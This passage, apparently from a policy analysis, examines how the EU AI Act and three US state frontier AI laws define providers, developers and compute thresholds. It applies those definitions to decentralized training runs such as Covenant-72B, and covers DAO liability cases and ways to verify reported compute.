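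The official rules are most lenient on distillation. The Commission counts the operations a teacher model uses to generate private training data but not those used to train the teacher. An earlier draft of the guidelines did count them, according to Casper and colleagues, who consider the omission the most important loophole to close. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training budget of $6 million excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. Similarly, a company could train a very large teacher in its own data center and have a decentralized network of volunteers train a smaller model on its answers, and the smaller model's compute total could remain low.

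### Raw and effective compute

These totals all measure raw compute, the number of operations the machines performed. Effective compute is the amount a well-run reference project, such as a centralized one, would need to produce an equally good model. In decentralized training, effective compute is usually lower than raw compute because splitting a run into many replicas and compressing their updates makes learning less efficient.

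It is uncertain how far Covenant-72B's effective compute falls below the compute it used. The formula that Google researchers fitted to their DiLoCo experiments implies that a run with 20 replicas needs about twice the compute of a centralized run, which would put Covenant-72B's effective compute at 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But in the two-billion-parameter test of SparseLoCo, the method Covenant AI used, the loss was only 0.9% higher than with ordinary training. That corresponds to about 1.2 times the compute, which would make the figure 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Both estimates extrapolate from much smaller models, and both are above 10^23 FLOP.

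A raw-compute threshold can therefore overstate what a decentralized model can do, especially if thousands of small operators each train a replica, but it can also understate it. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with 57% of the raw compute, probably helped by better data. Its effective compute would be higher than its raw compute if measured against a 2023 project. Effective compute depends on the reference project, and a regulator would have to keep choosing a new one as methods improve.

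I expect this would make effective compute unworkable as the main measure for a legal threshold, however well it tracks capability. With raw compute, everyone at least counts the same thing. The EU can correct some of the errors of a raw compute threshold afterward, because a provider could cite a decentralized model's poor results to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

### Standards still to be written

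Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemized reports that list each activity, the compute it used and the reasons for any exclusion. They would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and a law's requirements would apply to a model that exceeded either one. New York's 2025 text required a model to exceed both. Cost would be hard to measure in a decentralized run, where some operators lend idle GPUs for free and others are paid in cryptocurrency whose price changes daily.

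Casper and colleagues' proposal also leaves open the main question about decentralized training. It treats several organizations in a formal partnership as one developer, so that the partners can't split a project to stay under a threshold. But operators who join through a blockchain may have no agreement with each other. In a footnote, Casper and colleagues leave "crowdsourced or federated approaches" to future standards.

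The European Commission hasn't filled this gap either. In April 2026, it still gave the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds in its published answers to questions about the guidelines and mentioned no revision, although it has promised to review the guidelines when experience makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider how easily developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

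## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act puts every duty on the provider, including the duty to report a model's compute. The Act's rules for finished AI systems also cover companies that import, distribute or use them, but the European Commission points out in its published answers about the Act that the model rules have no such roles. An operator that supplies machines to a training run is therefore either the provider, with all the duties, or has no duties under the model rules.

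### The definition

A provider is a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free. The provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

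This definition does not depend on who owns the chips. A company could borrow every GPU from strangers and still be the provider, and an operator could perform most of a model's computation for that company without becoming the provider, as long as the company then released the model.

A model can be on the market without a public release. The Commission counts a model as on the market if its internal use affects people's rights or is essential to a service for others. If a group of hospitals jointly trained a general-purpose model and used it on patients in the EU, the rules could apply even if the model never left the group. The Act does not cover models built and used only for scientific research.

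In section 3.1 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives four examples of who the provider is:

- A develops a model and places it on the market. A is the provider.
- B develops a model on A's behalf, and A places it on the market. A is the provider.
- A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C hosts. A is the provider.
- A "collaborative or consortium" has different people or organizations develop a model for it and places the model on the market. The provider is "usually the coordinator", but it might be the collaborative or consortium itself.

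The last example is the closest the Commission comes to addressing decentralized training. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules, used almost the same words in its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), and a month of public comments changed little. The guidelines don't define "coordinator" or explain when the group would be the provider instead. The Commission's wording favors the coordinator, whereas artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* treats the coordinator and the group as equal candidates and makes the choice depend on the facts and contracts.

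In its published answers, the Commission acknowledges that whoever trains a model may not be in charge of its development, whether contractually, economically or technically. It therefore uses a more useful test, which is under whose authority the training takes place. Contracts are one factor in deciding this. Similarly, according to a footnote in the guidelines, control over a model's parameters may be an important factor when it is unclear whether the original provider or someone else has modified the model.

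None of this guidance is binding, including the official text on the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The roles in a decentralized run

The table applies the definition to the people and organizations involved in a typical run:

| Role | Develops the model or has it developed? | Places it on the market under its own name? | Likely the provider? |
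|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the training protocol | No, only the method | No | No |
| Coordinator | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Operator | Trains it, but for someone else | Not unless it releases its own copy | No |
| Funder or token holder | Only if it has authority over the training | Rarely | Usually not |
| Publisher of the parameters | Only if it also ran or commissioned the training | Yes, if it is the first to supply the model | Only if it meets both conditions |

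The coordinator's row has the firmest support because the Commission names that role. An operator resembles B in the second example, who develops a model on A's behalf. The comparison is imperfect because B presumably has a contract with A, and an operator in a permissionless run may not have one. Still, an operator that trains on someone else's design, data and schedule is hard to describe as working under its own authority. The other rows are inferences from the definition.

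An operator might become a provider by releasing the model itself. Under DiLoCo, each operator has a full copy at the end of every round, so one of them could publish the model under its own name before the coordinator does. That operator would have been the first to supply the model and would have done part of the development. Whether a twentieth of the training is enough to count as developing a model is an open question.

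Funders are harder to classify. A foundation that commissions a run and releases the result under its own name is the provider, even if it owns no GPUs and employs no engineers. Someone who only holds a network's tokens does neither. If token holders vote on the model's design and release, they start to look like the "collaborative" in the Commission's example, and the provider would then be the group or its coordinator rather than each voter.

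The publisher is usually the coordinator. A website that hosts the files is not the provider, and neither is someone who uploads another copy later, because the first supply has already happened. If the model were leaked, the definition of provider, read literally, would fit neither the leaker, who supplied the model without developing it, nor the developer, who did not place it on the market.

A similar gap could open if a run had no coordinator, for example if software fixed the rules and participants voted on everything else. The group of participants would be the obvious candidate for provider, but a provider has to answer requests for information and pay fines. It is unclear whether a set of anonymous blockchain addresses could be an "other body" that does those things. The problem is hypothetical so far, because a company chose the design and data in each of the main public runs.

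A coordinator outside the EU can also try to stay out of the EU market. If it clearly and unequivocally rules out the model's distribution and use there, but another company builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, the Commission's guidelines count that company as the model's provider. That company would then need to document a training run it had no part in.

### Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1

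Covenant-72B generates text and was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, so it meets the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. Covenant AI chose the design and the data, did the chat fine-tuning and gave the model its name. The parameters are public, and a first upload to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market if people in the EU can download it.

Covenant AI is therefore very likely the provider. The least certain requirement is commercial activity, since the model is free. But the Act explicitly covers models supplied for free, and Covenant AI is a startup that earned cryptocurrency from the network on which it trained the model. The 70 or more participants who contributed computation were probably not providers, because they worked on Covenant AI's model and did not release it. Bittensor supplied the payments, but that alone doesn't make its founders or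 token holders providers. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 shouldn't matter, because the definition depends on who developed and released the model.

These conclusions about Covenant-72B are inferences from the definition and the examples, not findings by the Commission. They would be less certain if Covenant AI had only written the software and a separate group had chosen the data and released the model.

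INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^23, so it probably isn't a general-purpose model under the guidelines. The Commission could still treat it as one if it were unusually versatile, but its test scores give little evidence of that. If it did qualify, Prime Intellect would be the provider, for much the same reasons as Covenant AI.

The AI Office's draft would have presumed INTELLECT-1 to be a general-purpose model, because it set the threshold at 10^22 and INTELLECT-1 used six times that much compute. The Commission says it raised the threshold because several of its small reference models came from academic groups and nonprofits that trained them only for research. Prime Intellect is neither an academic group nor a nonprofit, but it also benefited from the change.

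The two models also have different deadlines. Duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, so they applied to Covenant-72B from its release. Providers of older models, which would include INTELLECT-1, have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many projects start from an existing model. When someone modifies another provider's model, the Commission considers them the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

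If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, one of two fixed limits applies:

- **Original model with systemic risk:** a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Any other general-purpose model:** a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The main limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, someone modifying a large model would become a provider after training on less new data than someone modifying a small one.

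A modifier that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties. The limit applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model. A coordinator therefore can't avoid responsibility by splitting a run into many small modifications and assigning each to a different operator.

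Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training Alibaba's QwQ-32B. This added only about 1% to the compute already used to train QwQ-32B, so under the limit on added compute, Prime Intellect probably did not become the provider of a new model.

If Alibaba had published nothing that allowed the original compute to be estimated, the limit would have fallen to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Prime Intellect's updates, at roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP, would still have been below it, but a run five times as large, or about 1% of the original compute, would have exceeded it. A modifier can therefore become a provider more easily when it knows too little about the original model to estimate its compute.

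### A chain of small modifications

The one-third limit works less well when several groups modify a model in turn. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the systemic-risk threshold. Four independent groups then train it further, one after another, and each publishes its version. Each adds 30% of the first model's compute:

| | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the model it received | Running total (FLOP) |
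|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5 × 10^24 | – | 5 × 10^24 |
| Group A | 1.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Group B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 23% | 8 × 10^24 |
| Group C | 1.5 × 10^24 | 19% | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Group D | 1.5 × 10^24 | 16% | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Inherited compute counts toward a model's total, so D's version exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for presuming systemic risk. But none of the four groups added more than a third, so by the Commission's indicator none of them is a provider. The first developer is the provider only of the original model, which was below the threshold, so by that indicator nobody is responsible for the total compute.

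Section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, on modifiers and systemic risk, doesn't apply because it covers only modifications of a model that already had systemic risk, and C's version did not.

The AI Office's draft included a rule for this situation. A modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. Group D would have had to notify the Commission and assess the risks of the whole model, not just of its own changes. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed those risks, since the original model was below the threshold. The Commission left this rule out of the final guidelines and doesn't explain why in them.

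This may be a gap in the guidelines rather than in the Act. The one-third limit is only an indicator of whether a modification made a significant difference. The Commission could argue that taking a model over the systemic-risk threshold is a significant change in systemic risk, whatever share of the compute the modification used. That would make D the provider. The argument is reasonable, but a group could reply that it had relied on the published limit.

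The result also depends on whether "original model" means the first model or the version each group received, which the guidelines don't settle. If each group added compute equal to 30% of that used to train the version it received, the total would pass 10^25 after three groups. The second group's contribution would be 30% of the version it received but 39% of the first model, so the group would be a provider only if the first model counts as the original.

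The gap also arises only if the four groups are independent. If they planned the chain together, they would resemble a consortium, and its coordinator would usually be the provider. The same is true of the operators in a single DiLoCo run, who train at the same time under one coordinator. The gap is therefore a bigger problem for successive open releases than for the decentralized runs companies have organized so far.

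### Open models and token rewards

The provider of an open model can have fewer duties. It doesn't need to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal what data went into it.

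To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only license doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large users to pay.

The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts indirect charges too, such as requiring users to buy a support contract or hosting the model only on a website that requires payment or shows advertisements. The provider can sell optional services if the model remains free without them.

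This condition concerns what users give in return for the model. Token rewards go from the network to the operators who train the model, so they probably don't disqualify a model that anyone can download for free. The Commission hasn't addressed token rewards in its guidelines. If Covenant-72B's license meets the conditions, Covenant AI should be able to use the exemptions even though operators earned TAO. The same payments could help show that the project was a commercial activity, which would bring it within the Act in the first place.

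If a network required tokens for access to its model, its provider would have all the ordinary duties, because users would be paying. The same would be true of a network designed so that the full set of parameters never exists in one place, because it could not publish them.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. They are based on the idea that an open release already provides much of the information the documentation would contain. The Commission doesn't consider openness enough for the most advanced models, whose providers also have to evaluate them and reduce their risks. An open release lets people inspect a model but doesn't ensure that anyone has tested it for serious dangers.

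A coordinator whose training run crossed 10^25 FLOP would lose the exemptions and become responsible for the cybersecurity of the model and its "physical infrastructure". A company training in its own data center has one set of buildings to protect, but the coordinator of a DiLoCo run would presumably have to protect machines that belong to dozens of operators, each with a full copy of the unfinished model. A coordinator that lets anyone join would find it hard to give credible assurances that those machines are secure.

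### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup with a turnover of €20 million, 3% would be €600,000, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

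The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. That page, written before the powers took effect, mentions no case against a collaborative project, and neither do the guidelines or the Commission's published answers. The legislature recently amended the Act, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, lists no new definition of provider among the changes. The most specific official guidance for a decentralized run is still the consortium example and the question of under whose authority the training took place.

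The new powers would work best against a company such as Covenant AI, which has a name, a founder and control over future releases. Even then, a recall could stop the company from distributing the model but could not retrieve copies that others had downloaded. If a training run had no coordinator, the Commission would have to establish who the provider was before it could order anyone to act or impose a fine.

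## Who is the developer under US law

Three US states have passed laws regulating developers of the largest AI models. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws have a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B, and no known decentralized run comes close to it. For now, the question is how the laws would apply to a much larger run.

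Under the American laws, the developer is whoever trained the model or started the training, so a company can be a "frontier developer" without having released anything. In the EU, by contrast, the provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.

### Three definitions

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". That person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two conditions. (That is the Assembly's print of the bill; the governor signed the Senate's.)

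An early Illinois draft also used California's wording. The final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits the phrase about what the person has used and covers a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications".

The laws also differ on who can be a "person". New York and Illinois list individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and several other forms, and end with any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 has no definition, so a court would have to look to other California law. The likely results are:

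| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator that designs and starts the run | Very likely a developer | Very likely | Very likely |
| Operator with a thousandth of the compute | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Network with no coordinator | Unclear, since "person" is undefined | Possibly, as a group acting in concert | Possibly, as a group acting in concert |

A company that designs and launches a run, as Covenant AI did, has initiated the training on any ordinary reading. It has probably also "used" the computing power of other people's machines, though this is less clear. Many AI companies train on chips they rent from cloud providers, and the laws would fail to cover many of their intended targets if only a chip's owner could count as using it. A coordinator directs the operators' machines much as those companies direct rented chips. Since intending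 to use enough compute is sufficient, the coordinator could become a frontier developer when the run starts. However, the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, which leaves some doubt about whether an unfinished model counts.

An operator that supplies a thousandth of such a run helps to train the model, but in California and New York it hasn't used enough compute to be a developer on its own. In Illinois, the wording on computing power could refer to either the operator's share or the whole run. If it refers to the whole run, every operator would be a frontier developer, and hundreds of them would each have to publish a report on the same model. Legislators probably didn't want this.

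The phrase "acting in concert" matters most for a network without a coordinator, and neither New York nor Illinois defines it. In injury law, people generally act in concert when they agree, even tacitly, to pursue a common result. Operators who knowingly run the same software to train the same model arguably have such an agreement. They could reply that they compete for rewards and have never spoken to each other. If a court treated the group as the developer, it would have to decide which member should have published the report, because the laws don't assign duties within a group.

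Location is unlikely to protect a large network. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state, so one operator in Buffalo might be enough for the act to apply. The act exempts accredited colleges in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI. A university there could therefore contribute to a run without having duties under the act, while the run's coordinator remained covered.

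The laws are less clear about models that someone else has modified. An Illinois General Assembly draft would have made an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model and met the definition of a developer the developer of the new version, and relieved the original developer of responsibility for it. A senator's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) proposed deleting this passage, and the enacted law doesn't contain it. In New York, according to a memo by Governor Kathy Hochul quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original developer's report on an incident involving a modified model may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This seems to assume that the original developer can still have something to report, which would be awkward for a coordinator whose model anyone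 can download and retrain.

### Developers without revenue

All three laws put their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the only state that also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

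Smaller frontier developers also have duties, though fewer. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, New York requires a transparency report from every frontier developer that deploys a new model, and the other two states do the same. This short report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. Developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

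The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A coordinator with no revenue would therefore have duties but face none of these fines for ignoring them. A prosecutor might try to use another law, such as California's general ban on unlawful business practices.

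Payments in cryptocurrency probably wouldn't raise a network's revenue to the floor. At the rental prices Covenant-72B's operators faced, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $350 million. If a network paid its operators that much in new tokens within a year, and a court counted every token as the network's revenue, the network would still be $150 million below the floor. Counting the tokens as revenue is also doubtful, since a network that issues tokens to pay for work hasn't sold anything.

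The laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A cloud company that only lends servers to a run is not an affiliate of the coordinator. But if the developer is a group acting in concert, the group may have no revenue except what its members earn, and one member with $600 million in revenue could arguably make the whole network "large". The New York and Illinois definitions do not resolve this.

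The original text of New York's RAISE Act might have covered such a network more easily. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test. A network that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on compute but earns nothing could have counted as a large developer under the original test, but it would not under the revenue test.

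California's legislators knew their law was incomplete, and acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. People can raise the issue during the state's yearly review of the definitions. The California Department of Technology took comments on all three developer and model definitions until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

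### Federal law

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that preempts it. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) note in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at curbing such laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. As of early October 2026, no federal statute appears to have displaced any of the three state laws.

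The states have also prepared for federal rules that would apply alongside their own. California and New York can let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

### When there is no company

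No US court has decided who is legally responsible for a decentralized training run. The closest cases involve decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on how to run a piece of software and spend shared money. Federal courts in California have mostly rejected the idea, often held out as a hope by DAO founders, that there is nobody to sue if there is no company. None of the three main cases has yet had a full trial.

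The defendant in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* was a DAO that controlled software for trading with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX had built the software and handed control to token holders in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO in 2022 for running an unregistered trading business. It delivered the lawsuit through the DAO's online help chat and a forum post, and later served the two founders as identifiable token holders. The court accepted this and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association under California law. Nobody defended the DAO in court, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment. It found that the DAO was a "person" under the federal commodities law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

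The judgment was against the DAO and named no individual token holder. In an earlier $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders, the agency asserted that token holders who vote are personally liable for the organization's debts. Because the case against the DAO ended by default, no defendant challenged that position or argued the merits.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* concerned the same software under its earlier name. A hacker tricked one of its developers into revealing secret keys and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost a combined $1.7 million sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners can be partners even if they never meant to be, and each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. In March 2023, the court refused to dismiss the claim. It had not yet heard evidence,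 so it assumed that the users' allegations were true. It found a partnership plausible because token holders could vote on how the organization was run and what it did with its money. The founders and two investment firms that held tokens were therefore potentially liable.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the court distinguished more finely between token holders. Lido lets owners of the cryptocurrency Ether earn rewards by pooling their holdings. An investor who had lost money on Lido's token claimed that Lido had sold it illegally as an unregistered security. In November 2024, again on a motion to dismiss, the court found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners because they had allegedly taken a meaningful part in running it. The court dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures,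 because the complaint didn't allege enough involvement.

### Votes and training runs

These cases make it harder to argue that a network is too loose to be a legal person. If a DAO is a person under a federal law that lists "associations", there is a strong case that a similar network is one under New York's and Illinois's definitions, which include both associations and groups acting in concert. California's SB 53 doesn't define "person", but a court there could draw on the same law of unincorporated associations that the Ooki court used.

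The cases are weaker authority for holding operators liable. A DAO's token holders could change the software and spend the treasury, whereas operators in Covenant-72B had no vote on the design or the data and were paid to perform computation to someone else's specification. Under California partnership law, receiving a share of profits as payment for services doesn't create a presumption of partnership. On these facts, an operator resembles a contractor more than a co-owner.

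Other participants have more control. If token holders voted on which data to use, how large to make the model and whether to release it, they would be making the decisions a coordinator makes now. An active investor among them would look much like the three firms in the Lido case. A validator can also have more influence than a voter. In Gauntlet's first run, one validator supplied the list of updates for every round. Someone who held tokens but never voted would have the best argument against being held responsible, although that argument is weaker under the *Sarcuni* ruling, which relied on the right to vote, than under the Lido ruling.

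A volunteer network with no business or profits might not be a partnership. It could still be an unincorporated association, because that form doesn't require a profit motive. Plaintiffs could then sue the organization, but it would be less clear that its members had to pay.

Even clearly establishing personhood might achieve little under the state AI laws, because their fines apply only above $500 million in revenue. The DAO cases would matter more if a model caused harm and victims sued. New York and Illinois don't let private parties sue for violations of their acts, but both preserve existing rights and remedies, so a negligence claim like the one in *Sarcuni* would remain possible. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A wealthy coordinator could use that right to blame an operator that had submitted a malicious update.

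### Other ways to assign responsibility

Some critics see decentralized training as a reason to give up on compute thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article written after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, points out that a developer could split a run among several data centers so that its full size isn't visible from any one of them. This is a good objection to rules that make each data center identify customers who use a lot of compute, but a weaker one to the three state laws, which count the compute used for the whole model. The proposals below would change who has to answer for a model, but each is hard to apply to a decentralized network.

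Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that duties should apply to a developer as a whole, for example when its yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. This suits a laboratory whose risks come from its security, internal use of models and culture as much as from any one training run. The state laws already do some of this by requiring a company-wide risk framework. In a decentralized run, however, the operators pay for most of the machines. A coordinator with 20 employees could organize a $350 million run while spending little itself, and would look like a small research group. A regulator could add the operators' spending to the coordinator's, but would then have to decide again whether the coordinator and operators form one entity.

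**Revenue thresholds.** Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that thresholds based on compute or training cost cover startups that legislators want to exempt. They write for a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), which invests in AI startups and was a defendant in the Lido case. They have a clear financial interest, but part of their argument is sound. If one company spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million refining it, it isn't obvious what the second company's model cost. They add that as much as 90% of a model's real cost can come before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. Revenue is easier to measure, and companies with high revenue can afford lawyers.

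The attribution problem that Appenzeller and Perault raise applies better to chains of separate projects than to a single decentralized run, where a coordinator can estimate the total. Their revenue threshold has a more serious problem, because revenue measures commercial success and a network can train a powerful model and give it away. They compare AI development to Linux, the free operating system that thousands of people and companies built together. The comparison supports their point that contributions are hard to separate, but it also illustrates the problem with a revenue threshold. Linux runs much of the internet, and the project would fall below almost any such threshold because it sells nothing.

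**Duties on release.** A law could instead put duties on whoever makes a model available, without regulating its training. The state transparency reports partly work this way, since they are due when a developer deploys a model. The laws exclude copies given to others mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a DiLoCo coordinator doesn't deploy its model every time it sends operators the latest parameters. This approach suits a public launch by a named company. But any operator in a DiLoCo run could publish its copy anonymously, even before the coordinator has had a chance to test the model. The duty might also fall on someone who knows very little about the training, such as an operator who uploads the model but can't describe its training data.

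The partnership theory in *Sarcuni* suggests making everyone involved liable for the harm a model causes. Victims would then have someone to sue even if the coordinator disappeared or had no money, and operators would have a reason to ask what they were helping to train. But liability for the full amount is out of proportion to what an operator contributes or controls. A university that supplied 1% of the compute could owe all of the damages for a model it had no say in designing. Careful institutions with assets would leave, but anonymous operators would have little reason to, because plaintiffs can't find them. Hyperdimensional warns that heavy regulation could drive AI development out of sight, and shared liability could plausibly do that.

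Lawmakers could reduce that problem by tying liability to control. An operator that followed instructions would be liable only for its own misconduct, such as submitting a poisoned update, while those who chose the design, the data or the updates would be liable for the model.

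## Whether a regulator can verify the total

A regulator that knows who is responsible for a model still needs a way to check the reported compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical way to check them. When a company trains a model in its own data center, a regulator can at least compare the reported total with the building's size and electricity use. A decentralized run may have no such building, in which case the regulator relies heavily on what the people behind the run disclose.

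### Open, partly visible and concealed runs

Covenant-72B comes closest to an open run that publishes its records. Anyone can download the model, count its parameters and look up how the network scored each blockchain address. The number of training tokens is harder to check, but other published figures limit how wrong it can be. Reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold would have taken 21 times as many tokens as Covenant AI reported. If the network's roughly 135 chips had run at top speed for all 86 days, they would have performed 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. That chip count is a minimum, but reaching the threshold would have taken more than four times as many. A regulator could therefore be confident that the model was below the threshold, even if it could not confirm the exact total.

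An honest coordinator's report can also be incomplete, because the coordinator can't see whether operators processed extra data or how much work went into updates that the network never used. In Covenant-72B, those unused updates could have added 44% to the total. An addition of that size could push a run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold, but not a run at 2 × 10^24. Regulators could ask for a high and a low estimate, and request the operators' own records only when the threshold lies between the two.

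A concealed run leaves no declared model, schedule or ledger, so a regulator would have to start from chip sales, electricity use, payments and what participants say. If the model is released, its size and abilities are only weak evidence of how much compute was used, because good data or distillation can produce a capable model with little compute. A network that recruits strangers has to advertise, which makes its training hard to conceal, so concealment is mainly a concern with a single organization or a closed group.

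*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND, makes a similar distinction. They want a verifier to check that declared uses of compute are accurately reported and permitted, and also that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it. The public decentralized runs so far have only needed checks on declared compute, but many of the proposed tools are meant to find undeclared compute.

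### What each tool observes

| Tool | What it observes | What it assumes about the hardware | What remains when the hardware is dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The developer's own figure | Nothing, as long as someone knows the total | Nearly everything, if there is an honest coordinator |
| Registration of large clusters | The size and network speed of a cluster | Large runs need a large cluster with fast connections | Only operators big enough to register |
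| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents chips, and for how long | One customer rents most of the compute from one company | Each customer's rented share |
| Chip registries and location checks | Who owns advanced chips, and where they are | Large runs use data-center chips | Ownership of those chips, but not their use |
| Whistleblower rewards | What insiders know | Nothing | Many potential witnesses, most with partial knowledge |
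| Inspections | Machines, documents and staff at a site | There are few sites, and inspectors can find them | The coordinator's records and a sample of operators |

The EU already relies on self-reporting, and the European Commission can now enforce it by demanding information and imposing fines. Spreading training across sites mainly makes a false report harder to expose, because inspecting any one site would not reveal the total amount of computation.

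### Registers of large clusters

US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report very large clusters. Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the rule applied to a single data center with connections of 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s. That capacity takes about 44,000 B200 GPUs, which would perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days at half their top speed.

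The rule suited the largest companies' data centers, but it would have revealed nothing about Covenant-72B. The chips used in an average training round had about 1/330 of the capacity at which the rule applied, and they belonged to about 17 operators.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed more detailed reporting under the order. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes quarterly reports on models above 10^26 operations and on clusters with the same capacity but connections of at least 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have had to include their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order four months later.

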